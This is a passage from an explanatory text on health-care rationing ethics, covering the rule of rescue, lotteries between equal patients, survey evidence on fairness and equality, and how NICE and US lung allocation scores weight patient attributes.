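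### What weight does a rescue imply?

Suppose a rescue costs £1 million and gives the person rescued 10 QALYs. If the health service can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, the same money would buy 40. A funder who chooses the rescue while otherwise trying to maximise QALYs must be giving each rescued QALY a weight of at least 4. If the rescue costs £3 million, the alternative is 120 QALYs and the weight must be at least 12. In general,

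implied weight ≥ cost of rescue / (QALYs from rescue × cost of a QALY elsewhere)

The reverse calculation gives the most that a funder with a known weight should spend. A weight of 5 justifies spending up to 5 × 10 × £25,000, or £1.25 million.

Real budgets can imply weights much larger than these. Sinclair quotes an estimate that the money that buys 10 QALYs through kidney dialysis would buy 1,197 through campaigns to help people stop smoking. If the preference for dialysis came entirely from the rule of rescue, the rule's weight would be at least 120. But a health service may have other reasons for the same choice, including doubts about whether a bigger campaign would work as well as the existing ones, so the minimum weight implied for rescue could be lower.

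Instead of using a multiplier, the funder could add a fixed bonus for each person rescued. A bonus of 30 QALYs also makes the £1 million rescue above exactly level with the alternative. The two methods differ when the person has less to gain. If she would gain only 1 QALY, a multiplier of 4 justifies spending £100,000, while a bonus of 30 justifies £775,000. The bonus fits better with Sinclair's remark that rescuers would not have tried less hard to reach the miners trapped underground in Chile in 2010 if the miners had been 80 years old.

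Both versions have a stopping price, unlike absolute priority and an exception, which approve a rescue at any price. Under absolute priority, the funder always chooses a rescue over any other use of the money and considers cost only when choosing between rescues. Under an exception, the funder calculates costs and benefits in ordinary cases but stops calculating as soon as a case qualifies as a rescue. The two therefore differ when there are two ways to save the same person, because the funder compares their costs only under absolute priority.

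| Choice | Weight of 5 | Absolute priority | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue for £1 million, or 40 QALYs elsewhere | Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Rescue for £3 million, or 120 QALYs elsewhere | 120 QALYs | Rescue | Rescue |
| The same rescue by a £1 million or a £3 million route | Cheaper route | Cheaper route | No preference |

Few people would be indifferent in the last row, so an exception that removes cost from consideration entirely is implausible. A funder who prefers the cheaper route still considers cost, but will not sacrifice the life to reduce it.

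A utility function can imitate absolute priority as long as costs have a ceiling. If no rescue costs more than £30 million or yields less than 10 QALYs, any weight above 120 leads to the same choices between a rescue and other spending as absolute priority would. If some rescues yield as little as a tenth of a QALY, the weight has to exceed 12,000. We saw the same pattern with lexicographic orders. Only questions about very expensive rescues can show whether someone has a large weight or a strict priority, and most surveys don't include them.

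Strict priority also has a problem when rescues can fail. Jenni and Loewenstein mention an operation to separate conjoined twins with less than a 1 per cent chance of survival. If attempting a rescue takes priority over everything else, such an operation comes before any amount of preventive care. If only a successful rescue counts, the funder must decide how likely success has to be, which brings back either a threshold or a calculation of expected benefit. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker has objected that the rule can divert money to hopeless causes at the expense of every other patient.

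### What happens when the price goes up

*Evidence of a public preference for funding high cost ultra rare disorders* (Richardson, Iezzi and Maxwell, 2015) reports two surveys that varied the price of treatment. The researchers asked Australians to imagine a town of 1,000 people where five will get illness A and between 100 and 600 will get illness B. Both illnesses are fatal without treatment and have the same symptoms, but A costs much more to treat. Respondents moved a slider to divide a budget that was too small to cure everyone, and the program warned them whenever their choice reduced total health. The researchers excluded the 38 per cent of the 702 respondents whose answers suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and analysed the other 432.

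On average, people spent money on illness A in every scenario, although the money always bought fewer QALYs there. When the cost of treating A rose tenfold, from $2,000 to $20,000 per patient, they reduced the share of treatment they covered by 36 to 66 per cent, depending on the scenario, but still gave A a larger part of the budget than before.

Neither absolute priority nor a simple weight predicts this. In the cheapest scenario for A, people gave it 1.5 per cent of the budget, which paid for 89 per cent of a full cure. Another 0.2 per cent of the budget would have paid for the rest, and someone who gave these five patients strict priority would have spent it. Within each illness, every extra dollar bought the same amount of health, so someone who applied a simple weight and maximised weighted QALYs would have put as much money as possible into the illness with the better weighted return.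 Most averages fell between the extremes of funding A as much as possible and as little as possible, but a mixture of people who gave A everything and people who gave it nothing would also produce an intermediate average.

A curved score might describe the answers better. A small amount of treatment saved a patient's life, and further treatment only reduced disability, so respondents may have valued the first few dollars per patient far more than the last. They may also have disliked extreme inequality between the two groups.

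Richardson and colleagues favour the explanation that when many patients share the cost of an expensive treatment, each gives up very little, and people may regard a small contribution as part of being a citizen. Respondents usually covered more of A's treatment when more patients with illness B shared the loss, which fits this explanation. People who began with the highest price for A also gave it more in later questions, so the exact percentages depend partly on question order and not only on settled values.

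### Should a health service follow the rule?

Richardson and McKie (2000), in an earlier paper also called *The Rule of Rescue*, argue that QALYs leave out part of the benefit of a rescue. A standard gamble or a time trade-off measures what a patient's own health is worth to the patient, but not the relief of everyone who watched or the comfort people take from living in a society that will go to great lengths to save them. McKie and Richardson later proposed measuring these benefits separately with the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people helped in one way would be as good as a given number helped in another. Baron and Ubel illustrate the method with someone who rates a condition at 0.5, halfway between death and health. By that rating, curing 100 people is worth as much as saving 50 lives. If she would rather save 25 lives than cure the 100, she values a saved life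 at least twice as much as her rating implies.

This defence is utilitarian, and it requires little public comfort. The £1 million rescue produces 30 fewer QALYs than the alternative. In a country of 60 million people, the comfort would make up the difference if it were worth about 16 seconds of healthy life to each person. However, people might be just as comforted to learn that their health service saves as many lives as it can. Richardson and McKie also see a conflict with fairness, because a patient who happens to attract sympathy has no better claim than one who does not. They think the unfairness is worse when media coverage has created the demand for a rescue.

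Hope, a medical ethicist at Oxford, considered six arguments for paying more to save identifiable people and rejected all of them. He compared a drug that prevents one death among 2,000 people, at £20,000 per life-year, with a treatment at £50,000 per life-year for patients who would almost certainly die without it. A health authority that funds only the treatment must value a life-year gained by rescue at least 2.5 times as highly as one gained by prevention.

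One argument for the rule is that such rescues are rare, so a country can afford to spend a fortune on the occasional lost yachtsman. Hope replies that when we approve of these rescues, we imagine people giving up luxuries to pay for them, whereas a health authority has a fixed budget, so the money comes out of other patients' care and some of them may die. Another argument is that it would be callous to let a known person die. Hope thinks it is at least as callous to let people die for lack of a preventive drug, since they also have families and we fail to feel for them only because we can't picture them.

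The argument he takes most seriously concerns small risks. A man who cycles along a busy road to buy a Sunday newspaper accepts a tiny risk of death for a minor pleasure, and nobody thinks him irrational. He might accept a similar risk to help save a stranger. If most people would, a health authority could claim their consent to reduce each person's protection slightly and spend the money on rescues.

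Hope responds with the example of a trapped miner. As more people join the rescue party, the risk to each falls, but the number who die rises.

| Rescuers | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths | Sum of squared risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 0.0025 |

The last column uses the squared score from earlier. The miner's certain death scores 1, so someone using that score would send a million rescuers and lose about 50 of them to save one man. She would also consider a party of a million no worse than one of ten thousand, although ten times as many people would die. This is a serious objection to any model that treats small risks as negligible when it is applied to large populations.

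A defender of the rule might say that the volunteers are entitled to take the risk. Hope accepts that consent matters, but insists that volunteers must know the total number of expected deaths as well as their own risk. Patients who lose a preventive drug have not volunteered. He adds that people choosing rules for a society without knowing their own place in it should prefer the rules under which they are least likely to die.

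Someone in that position might also care about how she dies. Sinclair would rather give 9 extra weeks to people who have just learned that they have a month to live than 10 extra weeks to people of the same age who have known for twenty years. This reason to depart from maximising life-years doesn't depend on names or photographs. But the example supports a weight of only 10/9, or about 1.11, far below 4. Sinclair also proposes giving extra weight to people who would otherwise die young, but this would not help an 80-year-old miner.

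Other critics accept the rule for doctors but reject it for governments. Cookson, McCabe and Tsuchiya (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, think a humane health service should allow exceptional departures from cost-effectiveness in clinical decisions about identified individuals. They are much less willing to exempt a whole group of unidentified patients by national policy, because other unidentified patients would lose out. Lübbe objects that the two levels can't be separated, since a doctor can't rescue a patient with a drug that the government has declined to buy. The philosopher Mark Sheehan thinks policymakers may have both a duty to rescue and a duty to use money efficiently, and must weigh the two, which again means giving rescue a weight of some size.

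Exceptions for individuals also tend to spread. In 2005 health officials in Stoke refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin for one patient. After the health secretary questioned the decision, they gave way under public pressure. Treating one woman would have cost little, but other local health bodies soon began funding the drug too.

### Rules in Australia and England

Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee, which advises the government on which medicines to subsidise, mentions the rule of rescue by name. Under its 2016 guidelines, a medicine must meet four requirements: Australia has no other treatment for the condition; the condition is severe, progressive and likely to cause early death; it affects very few patients; and the medicine brings a worthwhile improvement. The committee turns to the rule only if it would otherwise be inclined to reject the medicine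 as not cost-effective, and even then the rule supplements the economic assessment rather than replacing it.

None of these conditions requires anyone to know who the patients are. The limit on patient numbers serves to control the total cost, which would otherwise be open-ended because the exception has no maximum price. Under the guidelines, therefore, threshold rules determine whether a case counts as a rescue, and the committee judges how much extra weight to give it.

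England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should fund, declined to adopt a rule of rescue in 2008, saying that it also had to consider anonymous patients who had nobody to argue their case. A year later, after several public disputes over cancer drugs, it relaxed its cost limit for life-extending treatments for patients with less than two years to live. Sinclair objects that if time to prepare for death is what matters, NICE should have counted the two years from the diagnosis, not from the decision about treatment.

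In 2022 NICE replaced that policy with weights for severity. It estimates how many QALYs a patient with the condition will lose compared with other people of the same age and sex. A loss of at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85 per cent of the QALYs the patient would otherwise have expected, receives a weight of 1.2. A loss of at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95 per cent, receives 1.7. A 30-year-old who loses 20 of an expected 45 QALYs qualifies for the higher weight, and so does an 80-year-old who loses 5.8 of an expected 6. The weight does not depend on whether death is imminent or whether the patient's case is publicly known.

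Even with these weights, there is a limit on spending per QALY. NICE's normal limit was long £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government announced an increase to between £25,000 and £35,000. At the top of the new range, the highest severity weight allows £59,500 per QALY. The rescue that costs £1 million for 10 QALYs would exceed this limit, at £100,000 per QALY.

It might pass if the patient had a very rare and severe disease of the kind NICE assesses under a separate programme. In 2017 NICE set a limit of £100,000 per QALY for these diseases. It also added a weight that is 1 for treatments that give each patient up to 10 QALYs and rises to 3 for those that give at least 30. The highest limit is therefore £300,000 per QALY, twelve times the £25,000 in our example. Since the weight depends on how much the patient gains, NICE would still reject a £3 million treatment that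 adds 10 QALYs, but could accept a £9 million treatment that adds 30.

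## What does a list of patient attributes leave out?

When people care about something a score ignores, a modeller can often add it as an attribute, as NICE did with severity. This works best for facts about a patient. But people also care about how someone made the choice, how all the patients fare together, and why an attribute is on the list.

### Tossing a coin between equals

Suppose patients A and B are alike in every respect and both need the one available kidney. The hospital can give it to A outright or toss a coin. If a transplant is worth 10 points whoever gets it, giving the kidney to A is worth 10 points, and the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points. A model that scores only who gets the kidney therefore gives both policies the same score, yet many people prefer the coin toss.

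The economist Peter Diamond made this objection in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a reply to John Harsanyi's 1955 argument that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi's proof assumes the independence axiom, which here means that if it doesn't matter whether A or B gets the kidney, it doesn't matter whether A gets it for certain or a coin toss decides between them. Diamond objected that it does matter, because only the coin toss gives B a fair chance.

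Adding another patient attribute can't solve the problem, because A and B would have the same value on it. The policies differ only in the chances they give A and B before anyone knows the result.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, therefore score the chances. They assume, among other things, that society strictly prefers an even lottery whenever it is indifferent between two policies and people disagree about which is better for them. From this they derive a formula that multiplies people's expected benefits together. For two patients, one version is

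score = λ(a² + b²) + 2ab

Here a and b are the expected benefits to A and B, and λ is at least 0 and less than 1. If a transplant is worth 1 and λ is 0.5, giving the kidney to A scores 0.5 and tossing a coin scores 0.75. If λ were 1, the formula would be (a + b)² and the two options would score the same.

The formula doesn't always recommend a lottery. Suppose A would gain 12 years and B 10. With λ at 0.5, the best policy is a lottery that gives A about a 59 per cent chance of getting the kidney. If A would gain at least twice as many years as B, the best policy is to give A the kidney outright.

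One objection to tossing a coin is that the hospital would never stop. If A wins, the hospital can again either give A the kidney, which scores 0.5, or toss again, which scores 0.75. Epstein and Segal reply that the hospital should judge the whole plan in advance. A plan to toss again whenever A wins gives A only a one-in-four chance and scores about 0.69, so a single toss is better. Once A has won, the patients no longer have equal claims, because B has already had a fair chance. But a model that receives only the two patients' records after the toss can't take this into account.

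Harsanyi also asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". Perhaps the accidents that put A ahead of B in the queue were already as fair as a coin toss. Epstein and Segal accept that another draw may then add nothing, and their theory doesn't determine when the first fair draw took place. Someone who thinks well-connected patients join the list early will not accept the queue as a fair draw.

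People may want a lottery for other reasons. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the victims should have been selected by lot, partly because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and partly because it guards against partiality. A utility model can account for partiality by counting the harm that biased officials do. Someone who wants a lottery only to guard against partiality will stop wanting one if the official is known to be impartial.

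### What fairness requires

The philosopher John Broome explains the appeal of lotteries in terms of claims. A person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them. A's children would benefit if A got the kidney, which is a reason to choose A, but it may not be something the hospital owes to A. A list that includes both dependents and medical need does not distinguish claims from other reasons.

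According to Broome, fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Because a kidney is indivisible, he proposes a weighted lottery instead. If A's claim has a strength of 3 and B's has a strength of 2, A should get a 60 per cent chance. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same formula, but there the 60 per cent is a prediction of how often people will choose A. If someone picks A in 60 per cent of her answers to a repeated question, she may be wavering, or she may be trying to give each patient a fair chance. Critics of Broome object that the right odds are almost impossible to calculate.

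Fairness in this sense does not require anyone to benefit. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness "has been perfectly achieved" if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. Throwing the kidney away would therefore be perfectly fair to two patients with equal claims. But the kidney would save a life, so Broome still has to weigh fairness against that good.

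### Including the coin in the outcome

A defender of utility models can reply that our descriptions of the outcomes leave out how the patient was chosen. "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "A gets the kidney because a doctor picked A" are different outcomes and can have different values. Suppose a fair toss adds 0.1 points. Tossing the coin is then worth the average of the two patients' scores plus 0.1, which is more than the value of giving the kidney directly to A whenever A's score exceeds B's by less than 0.2.

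Someone with an indecision margin of 0.2 behaves the same way, so a record of coin flips can't distinguish that person from someone who values equal chances. A researcher could try adding a drawback to the toss, for example by saying that it would delay the transplant and shorten the recipient's life by a month. Someone who values equal chances might accept the delay, but someone who just considers the patients too close to call has no reason to.

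A modeller who may redescribe outcomes after seeing a person's choices can fit a utility function to any pattern of choices, so the model rules nothing out. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" count as different outcomes, she hasn't contradicted herself, and a utility function can represent her choices.

Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This would allow the fair toss, but the modeller must then decide which preferences are rational before fitting any weights. A less ambitious solution is to fix the description and the size of the bonus first, then collect new choices to test the model. With a bonus of 0.1, the model predicts that the person will stop using the coin as soon as A's lead exceeds 0.2.

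### When people can refuse to discriminate

A model can treat people equally by giving sex and age a weight of zero, but it is hard to tell whether people want this from a survey that makes them pick one group, as the Moral Machine does. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, and allowed about half of them to answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, which implies a weight of about 2 points for being a woman under the logistic rule. Of those who had the third option, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment, which corresponds to a weight of zero for sex.

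Awad and colleagues replied that the wording made equal treatment too attractive. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third did not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as "indiscriminately" killing children and elderly people.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7), but 53.1 per cent wanted it to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Awad and colleagues point out that, on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. The second group came from a different source, which may account for part of the drop. So the wording probably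 affects the size of the majorities but can't explain why they exist.

The Moral Machine also collected unpublished data on equal treatment. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not count. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age. By contrast, about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Each Moral Machine slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own decisions, which may have influenced where people left it, although the results were similar among those who moved that particular slider.

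Visitors' decisions favoured high-status people, but visitors most often set the social-status slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suspect that the decisions reflect an implicit bias that visitors would not want anyone to act on. A weight fitted to the decisions would help predict a visitor's next decision but would misrepresent the policy the visitor supports.

People may also judge a policy differently from a single case. Someone may feel drawn to save the child in a particular picture without wanting every car to favour children. When Bigman and Gray asked 993 people which of two cars they would allow on the road, 89.9 per cent rejected the one that based its decisions on age, sex and status. They preferred the one that used only features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it had to swerve.

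### How everyone fares together

A score based on life-years gained treats a gain from 1 year to 6 the same as a gain from 20 years to 25. People who care about equality may want to help the patient who would otherwise die first. Sullivan (2020) tested how much total survival people would give up to help that patient, using a real transplant for a cat (*Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*).

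Kidney transplants for cats typically cost $12,000 to $18,000. Donors come from animal shelters, so money is scarce rather than organs. Sullivan told 311 Americans that one randomly selected participant's answers would determine which of two cats got $12,000 towards a transplant. He planned the transplant for spring 2021.

In one question, patient A would live 6 months without the transplant and 24 with it. Patient B would live 9 months without it and somewhere between 24 and 48 with it. Participants marked how long B's survival would have to be for them to switch from A to B. Sullivan summarised each person's answers with the formula

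value = (a^ρ + b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the patients' survival times, and ρ is lower for people who care more about equality.

| ρ | Point at which the person switches to B |
|---|---|
| 1 (only total survival matters) | 27 months |
| 0.5 | about 30 months |
| Close to 0 | 36 months |
| −1 | Never |

About 80 per cent of participants consistently switched to the longer-lived patient once the gain was large enough, while 3.9 per cent always chose the shorter-lived patient. The formula could describe 256 participants. Of these, 64 per cent had a positive ρ, which Sullivan counts as leaning towards total survival, and the rest leaned towards equality.

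Participants also answered hypothetical versions of the questions. For about a quarter of them, ρ had different signs in the hypothetical and real choices, but the average ρ barely changed. Sullivan concludes that hypothetical answers are reliable for groups but noisy for individuals. However, the hypothetical questions always came first, and people often change their answers when asked the same question again, so the real transplant may not have caused all of the sign changes.

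Sullivan also had participants rank five general rules. Forty per cent ranked maximising the increase in survival first, and 36 per cent gave first place to the rule that the organ should go to whoever would live longest with it. This latter rule ignores how long the patients would live without a transplant. Sullivan suggests that some people care about making good use of a donated organ as well as about the patients. Most participants ranked random selection fourth, ahead only of performing no transplant. This doesn't contradict Diamond, because the patients in these questions were not alike.

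When choosing between individual patients, only 27 per cent of participants followed the same rule in all four questions.

A model can include the concern for equality in Sullivan's formula without comparing the patients' lifespans. When ρ is close to 0, the person chooses the patient whose survival would grow by the larger factor. A's survival would quadruple, from 6 months to 24, so B's would also have to quadruple, from 9 months to 36, to match it. Each patient can therefore have a separate score, as long as the score is a curved function of survival.

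Some people may care about the gap between how long different patients survive. For example, someone might add up everyone's survival in months, then subtract half the difference between the longest and the shortest.

| | A gets the transplant | B gets the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of A and B | 24 and 9 | 6 and 30 |
| Value with only these two patients | 33 − 7.5 = 25.5 | 36 − 12 = 24 |
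| Value if a third patient will live 60 months either way | 93 − 25.5 = 67.5 | 96 − 27 = 69 |

This person chooses A when there are two patients but B when there is a third, even though the decision doesn't affect whether the third patient survives. No fixed scores for A and B can produce both choices, so the model has to score whole outcomes instead of individual patients.

### Attributes that nobody may use

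Nearly everyone Keswani and colleagues interviewed ruled out race as a factor. Leaving race out of the data may not be enough to respect this, because a model could still learn to discriminate.

In a hypothetical city, a biased committee takes one point off the score of every patient from a minority. The minority makes up 80 per cent of patients in the north and 20 per cent in the south. The two districts have equally many patients, who are otherwise alike. If a researcher fits linear weights to the committee's scores and includes both race and district, race gets a weight of −1 and district gets 0. Setting the weight on race to zero then removes the bias. If the researcher leaves race out, living in the north gets a weight of −0.6, because the average northern patient has lost 0.8 points and the average southern patient 0.2. This second model doesn't include race, but it still penalises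 most of the minority, along with the other patients in the north.

Removing this bias does not guarantee equal results. If members of the minority have had worse health care all their lives, they may gain fewer years from a transplant. They will then receive fewer kidneys under a score based on life-years, even if race has zero weight. Whether to compensate for this is a separate decision.

A ban on using race is also stronger than a weight of zero. If a hospital always breaks ties in favour of the white patient, someone who merely gives race no weight has no reason to object, but someone who thinks using race is forbidden will object strongly. Like the preference for tossing a coin, the ban concerns how the hospital chooses.

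### Trade-offs that people refuse to make

Some people reject a trade-off however good the terms. For example, they might not let a rich patient buy a place at the front of the queue, even if the money would pay for many other transplants. In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called the values behind such refusals protected values, and argued that they come from rules against certain actions. In their experiments, people who refused a trade-off tended to say that the amount of harm was irrelevant and that what mattered was their own participation. They also tended to get angry at the idea and to deny that the trade-off was necessary.

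A very large weight can represent the refusal to sell a place in the queue, but not these other features of a protected value. If selling one place subtracts a million points, selling ten subtracts ten million, whereas someone with a protected value may consider one sale as bad as ten. The weight also implies that an official should sell one place if this would stop a colleague from selling ten, but an official who cares about her own participation will refuse.

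But people may not mean "never" literally. In later experiments by Baron and Sarah Leshner, some people who had called a value absolute stopped doing so after thinking about counterexamples.

In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied how people react when someone else considers such a trade-off. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or save the hospital a million dollars. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a life against money. In another version, the administrator had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off.

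People thought better of the administrator for deliberating at length over the two boys. But when the alternative was money, they thought worse of him for deliberating, even if he decided to save Johnny. A scoring system that calculates whether Johnny is worth a million dollars and then recommends the transplant might therefore offend even people who agree with the recommendation. Their reaction may depend heavily on how one describes the choice, since the million dollars could pay for other patients' treatment.

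### Past conduct and future behaviour

People who chose the lighter drinker in the survey by Freedman and colleagues may have expected the heavier drinker to damage the new kidney, or they may have blamed him for drinking. The first reason is a forecast, so it belongs with prognosis, but the second would apply even if he never drank again.

In *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* (2021), Everett, Maslen and colleagues tried to separate these reasons by surveying 428 British and 1,141 Norwegian doctors.

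| Statement | British doctors who agreed | Norwegian doctors who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Priority should depend on the patient's responsibility for the disease | 40% | 37% |
| Access to scarce organs should depend on it | 44% | 52% |
| Patients who break an agreement to change their lifestyle should get lower priority | 61% | 47% |
| Patients who are responsible for their disease should pay extra | 20% | 9% |

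Someone can support the third statement without blaming patients for getting ill. A patient who signs an agreement to stop smoking knows the consequences of breaking it, but he may not have known the consequences of smoking when he started. A model could include broken agreements as a yes-or-no attribute, but it would have to keep them separate from prognosis, because a patient who keeps the agreement may still have a worse outlook than one who breaks it.

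The survey also asked doctors to choose between two patients who needed a liver. One had alcoholic cirrhosis but had been sober for a year, and the other had a liver disease that was not his fault. In Norway, 50 per cent chose the second patient and 1 per cent chose the first. In Britain, the figures were 37 and 4 per cent. The rest, including well over half of the British doctors who answered, said they would toss a coin or did not know.

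Everett and colleagues attribute the preference for the second patient to responsibility alone, because the two patients could have equally good prospects. But the doctors weren't told that the first patient would stay sober, and some may have expected him to relapse. A better test would tell doctors that both patients will live equally long after the transplant.

In another case, the doctors had to refer one of two patients for a lung transplant. More of them chose a non-smoker in poor health than a lifelong smoker who was otherwise healthy (54 to 25 per cent in Britain, and 47 to 20 per cent in Norway). The smoker was still smoking, which could ruin the new lungs, so these choices don't clearly show that blame outweighed prognosis.

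The British figures are particularly uncertain, because only 6 per cent of the doctors invited took part, compared with 75 per cent in Norway. Both surveys also measured what doctors say, which may differ from how they treat their own patients.

Doctors do not apply a general principle of responsibility to all behaviour. In both countries, most would give lower priority to patients who smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs, but most would not do so for lack of exercise, dangerous sports or a poor diet. Everett and colleagues suggest that doctors see a clearer link between smoking and illness, or think that people can avoid smoking more easily than a bad diet. They may also expect treatment to work less well for smokers. The share of Norwegian doctors who thought smoking should count rose from 44 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in the new survey.

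Someone might hold past drinking against a patient only if it caused the disease, the patient knew the risk and he could have stopped. A fixed weight on drinking would misrepresent this view, because even heavy drinking wouldn't count if any of the three conditions were unmet. A model can include this interaction only if the hospital records all three facts. Blood tests can detect recent drinking, but no test can establish how much control a patient had over his drinking ten years ago.

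## How do transplant and triage systems combine scores with rules?

Organ allocation and triage systems often score patients, but they also use rules that no score can override. Exclusions remove patients before scoring, usually because the organ or machine wouldn't help them. Priority classes put one group ahead of another regardless of their scores. Points rank the patients within a class, and tie-breakers, such as age or a lottery, are used to separate patients with equal scores.

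A system can use the same fact in several of these ways. American lung allocation has used blood type to exclude patients who can't accept a donor's lungs, to sort the remaining patients into classes and, more recently, to award points.

### Points for lungs in the United States

In 2024, 3,710 people joined the American lung waiting list and surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*. When a donor becomes available, a computer ranks the medically eligible candidates, and the first candidate's hospital gets the first offer. Since March 2023, the ranking has depended on a composite allocation score between 0 and 100.

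The score is designed to help urgent patients, favour those who will live longest after a transplant, compensate people who are hard to match, improve access for children and past organ donors, and limit travel. The weights below come from HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). HRSA is the federal agency that oversees transplantation, and the OPTN is the national network that sets allocation policy.

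| Attribute | Weight before May 2026 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height, which determines whose lungs will fit | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
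| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

The computer converts each attribute into a rating between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. The score is therefore additive, but much of it isn't linear. For patients aged 12 or over, the urgency rating is

rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days the patient is expected to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient whose d falls from 365 to 335 gains 0.3 points, while one whose d falls from 60 to 30 gains 4.4, because the second patient may not live to receive another offer.

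The score itself includes some rules. Patients who join the list before their eighteenth birthday get 18.89 points that those who join later do not. To earn as many points for urgency, an adult would have to be expected to live only about 24 days without a transplant. Children under 12 get their urgency points from one of two priority classes, worth 1.80 and 0.42 points, instead of from the urgency formula.

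### A boundary at 250 nautical miles

Until 2023, the computer first sorted lung candidates into classes and used a medical score only to rank candidates within each class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, count 36 classes in each list. Candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor came before those further away, and within that circle, candidates with the donor's blood type came before those with a different but compatible type. As an example of what could go wrong, Miller and Alcorn describe a very urgent patient 251 miles away ranking below a much healthier one at 249 miles.

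We can apply the current formulas to their example. Suppose the donor has type O blood, and two adults are the same height and have no antibodies that complicate matching.

| | Patient P | Patient Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 249 miles: 12.90 points | 251 miles: 12.90 points |
| Blood type | O: 4.72 points | A: 0.29 points |
| Expected days in the next year without a transplant | 330: 0.36 points | 60: 13.51 points |
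| Expected days in the five years after a transplant | 1,500: 19.40 points | 1,200: 15.52 points |
| Total, leaving out equal points for height | 37.38 | 42.21 |
| Rank under the old classes | First | Second |
| Rank under the score | Second | First |

The extra two miles lower Q's score by about 0.003 points. Under the old rule, they put Q behind every eligible candidate inside the circle, however urgent Q's case was. Under the score, P still ranks ahead if Q is only slightly more urgent, but Q overtakes P once Q's forecast survival without a transplant drops below about 106 days.

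Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a choice model to the lists that the old system produced. For adult donors, the weights were 81 per cent for proximity, 10 for medical priority, 5 for blood type and 4 for age. Researchers who fit weights to human choices rarely know the procedure behind them, but here the procedure is published, and it involved no trade-off between distance and urgency. Urgency still mattered despite the low weight on medical priority, because the medical score, which combined urgency and prognosis, decided the order within each class.

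The classes also protected patients with type O blood by putting patients with the same blood type as the donor first. Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, but patients of every other blood type can accept those lungs too. After the classes were removed, the points for blood type had to provide this protection. The OPTN changed the policy in September 2023 to improve access for type O patients, and in 2025 the lung committee was still proposing further help for them.

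### How the committee chose the weights

In 2020 the OPTN invited patients, transplant professionals and the public to complete an exercise called the analytic hierarchy process, and 196 people took part. They compared attributes two at a time, judging which should matter more, and a formula turned their judgements into weights. These comparisons have the same weakness as the importance ratings discussed earlier, because they don't specify how much survival is at stake, whereas a choice between two patients does.

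Respondents gave about 40 per cent of the weight to the biological traits that make patients hard to match, but the committee gave these traits 15 per cent in the final score. Before settling on that figure, the committee commissioned computer simulations of four sets of weights, including one that used the 40 per cent, and then of six more. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also calculated how far each goal could be advanced at the expense of the others, and found that raising the weight given to child patients above 30 per cent brought them no further benefit.

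All six simulations in the later round predicted fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer organs travelling by air and a longer median journey. The committee chose the option that weighted urgency and outcomes equally and gave distance 10 per cent. It also extended the post-transplant forecast from one year to five, partly because some respondents had complained that one year was too short. An analysis had found that the longer forecasts were about as reliable as the one-year ones.

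Simulation can show how a weight affects deaths and travel, but not how many extra adult deaths would be acceptable for the sake of a child, which is presumably why the committee also needed the survey.

### Results since 2023

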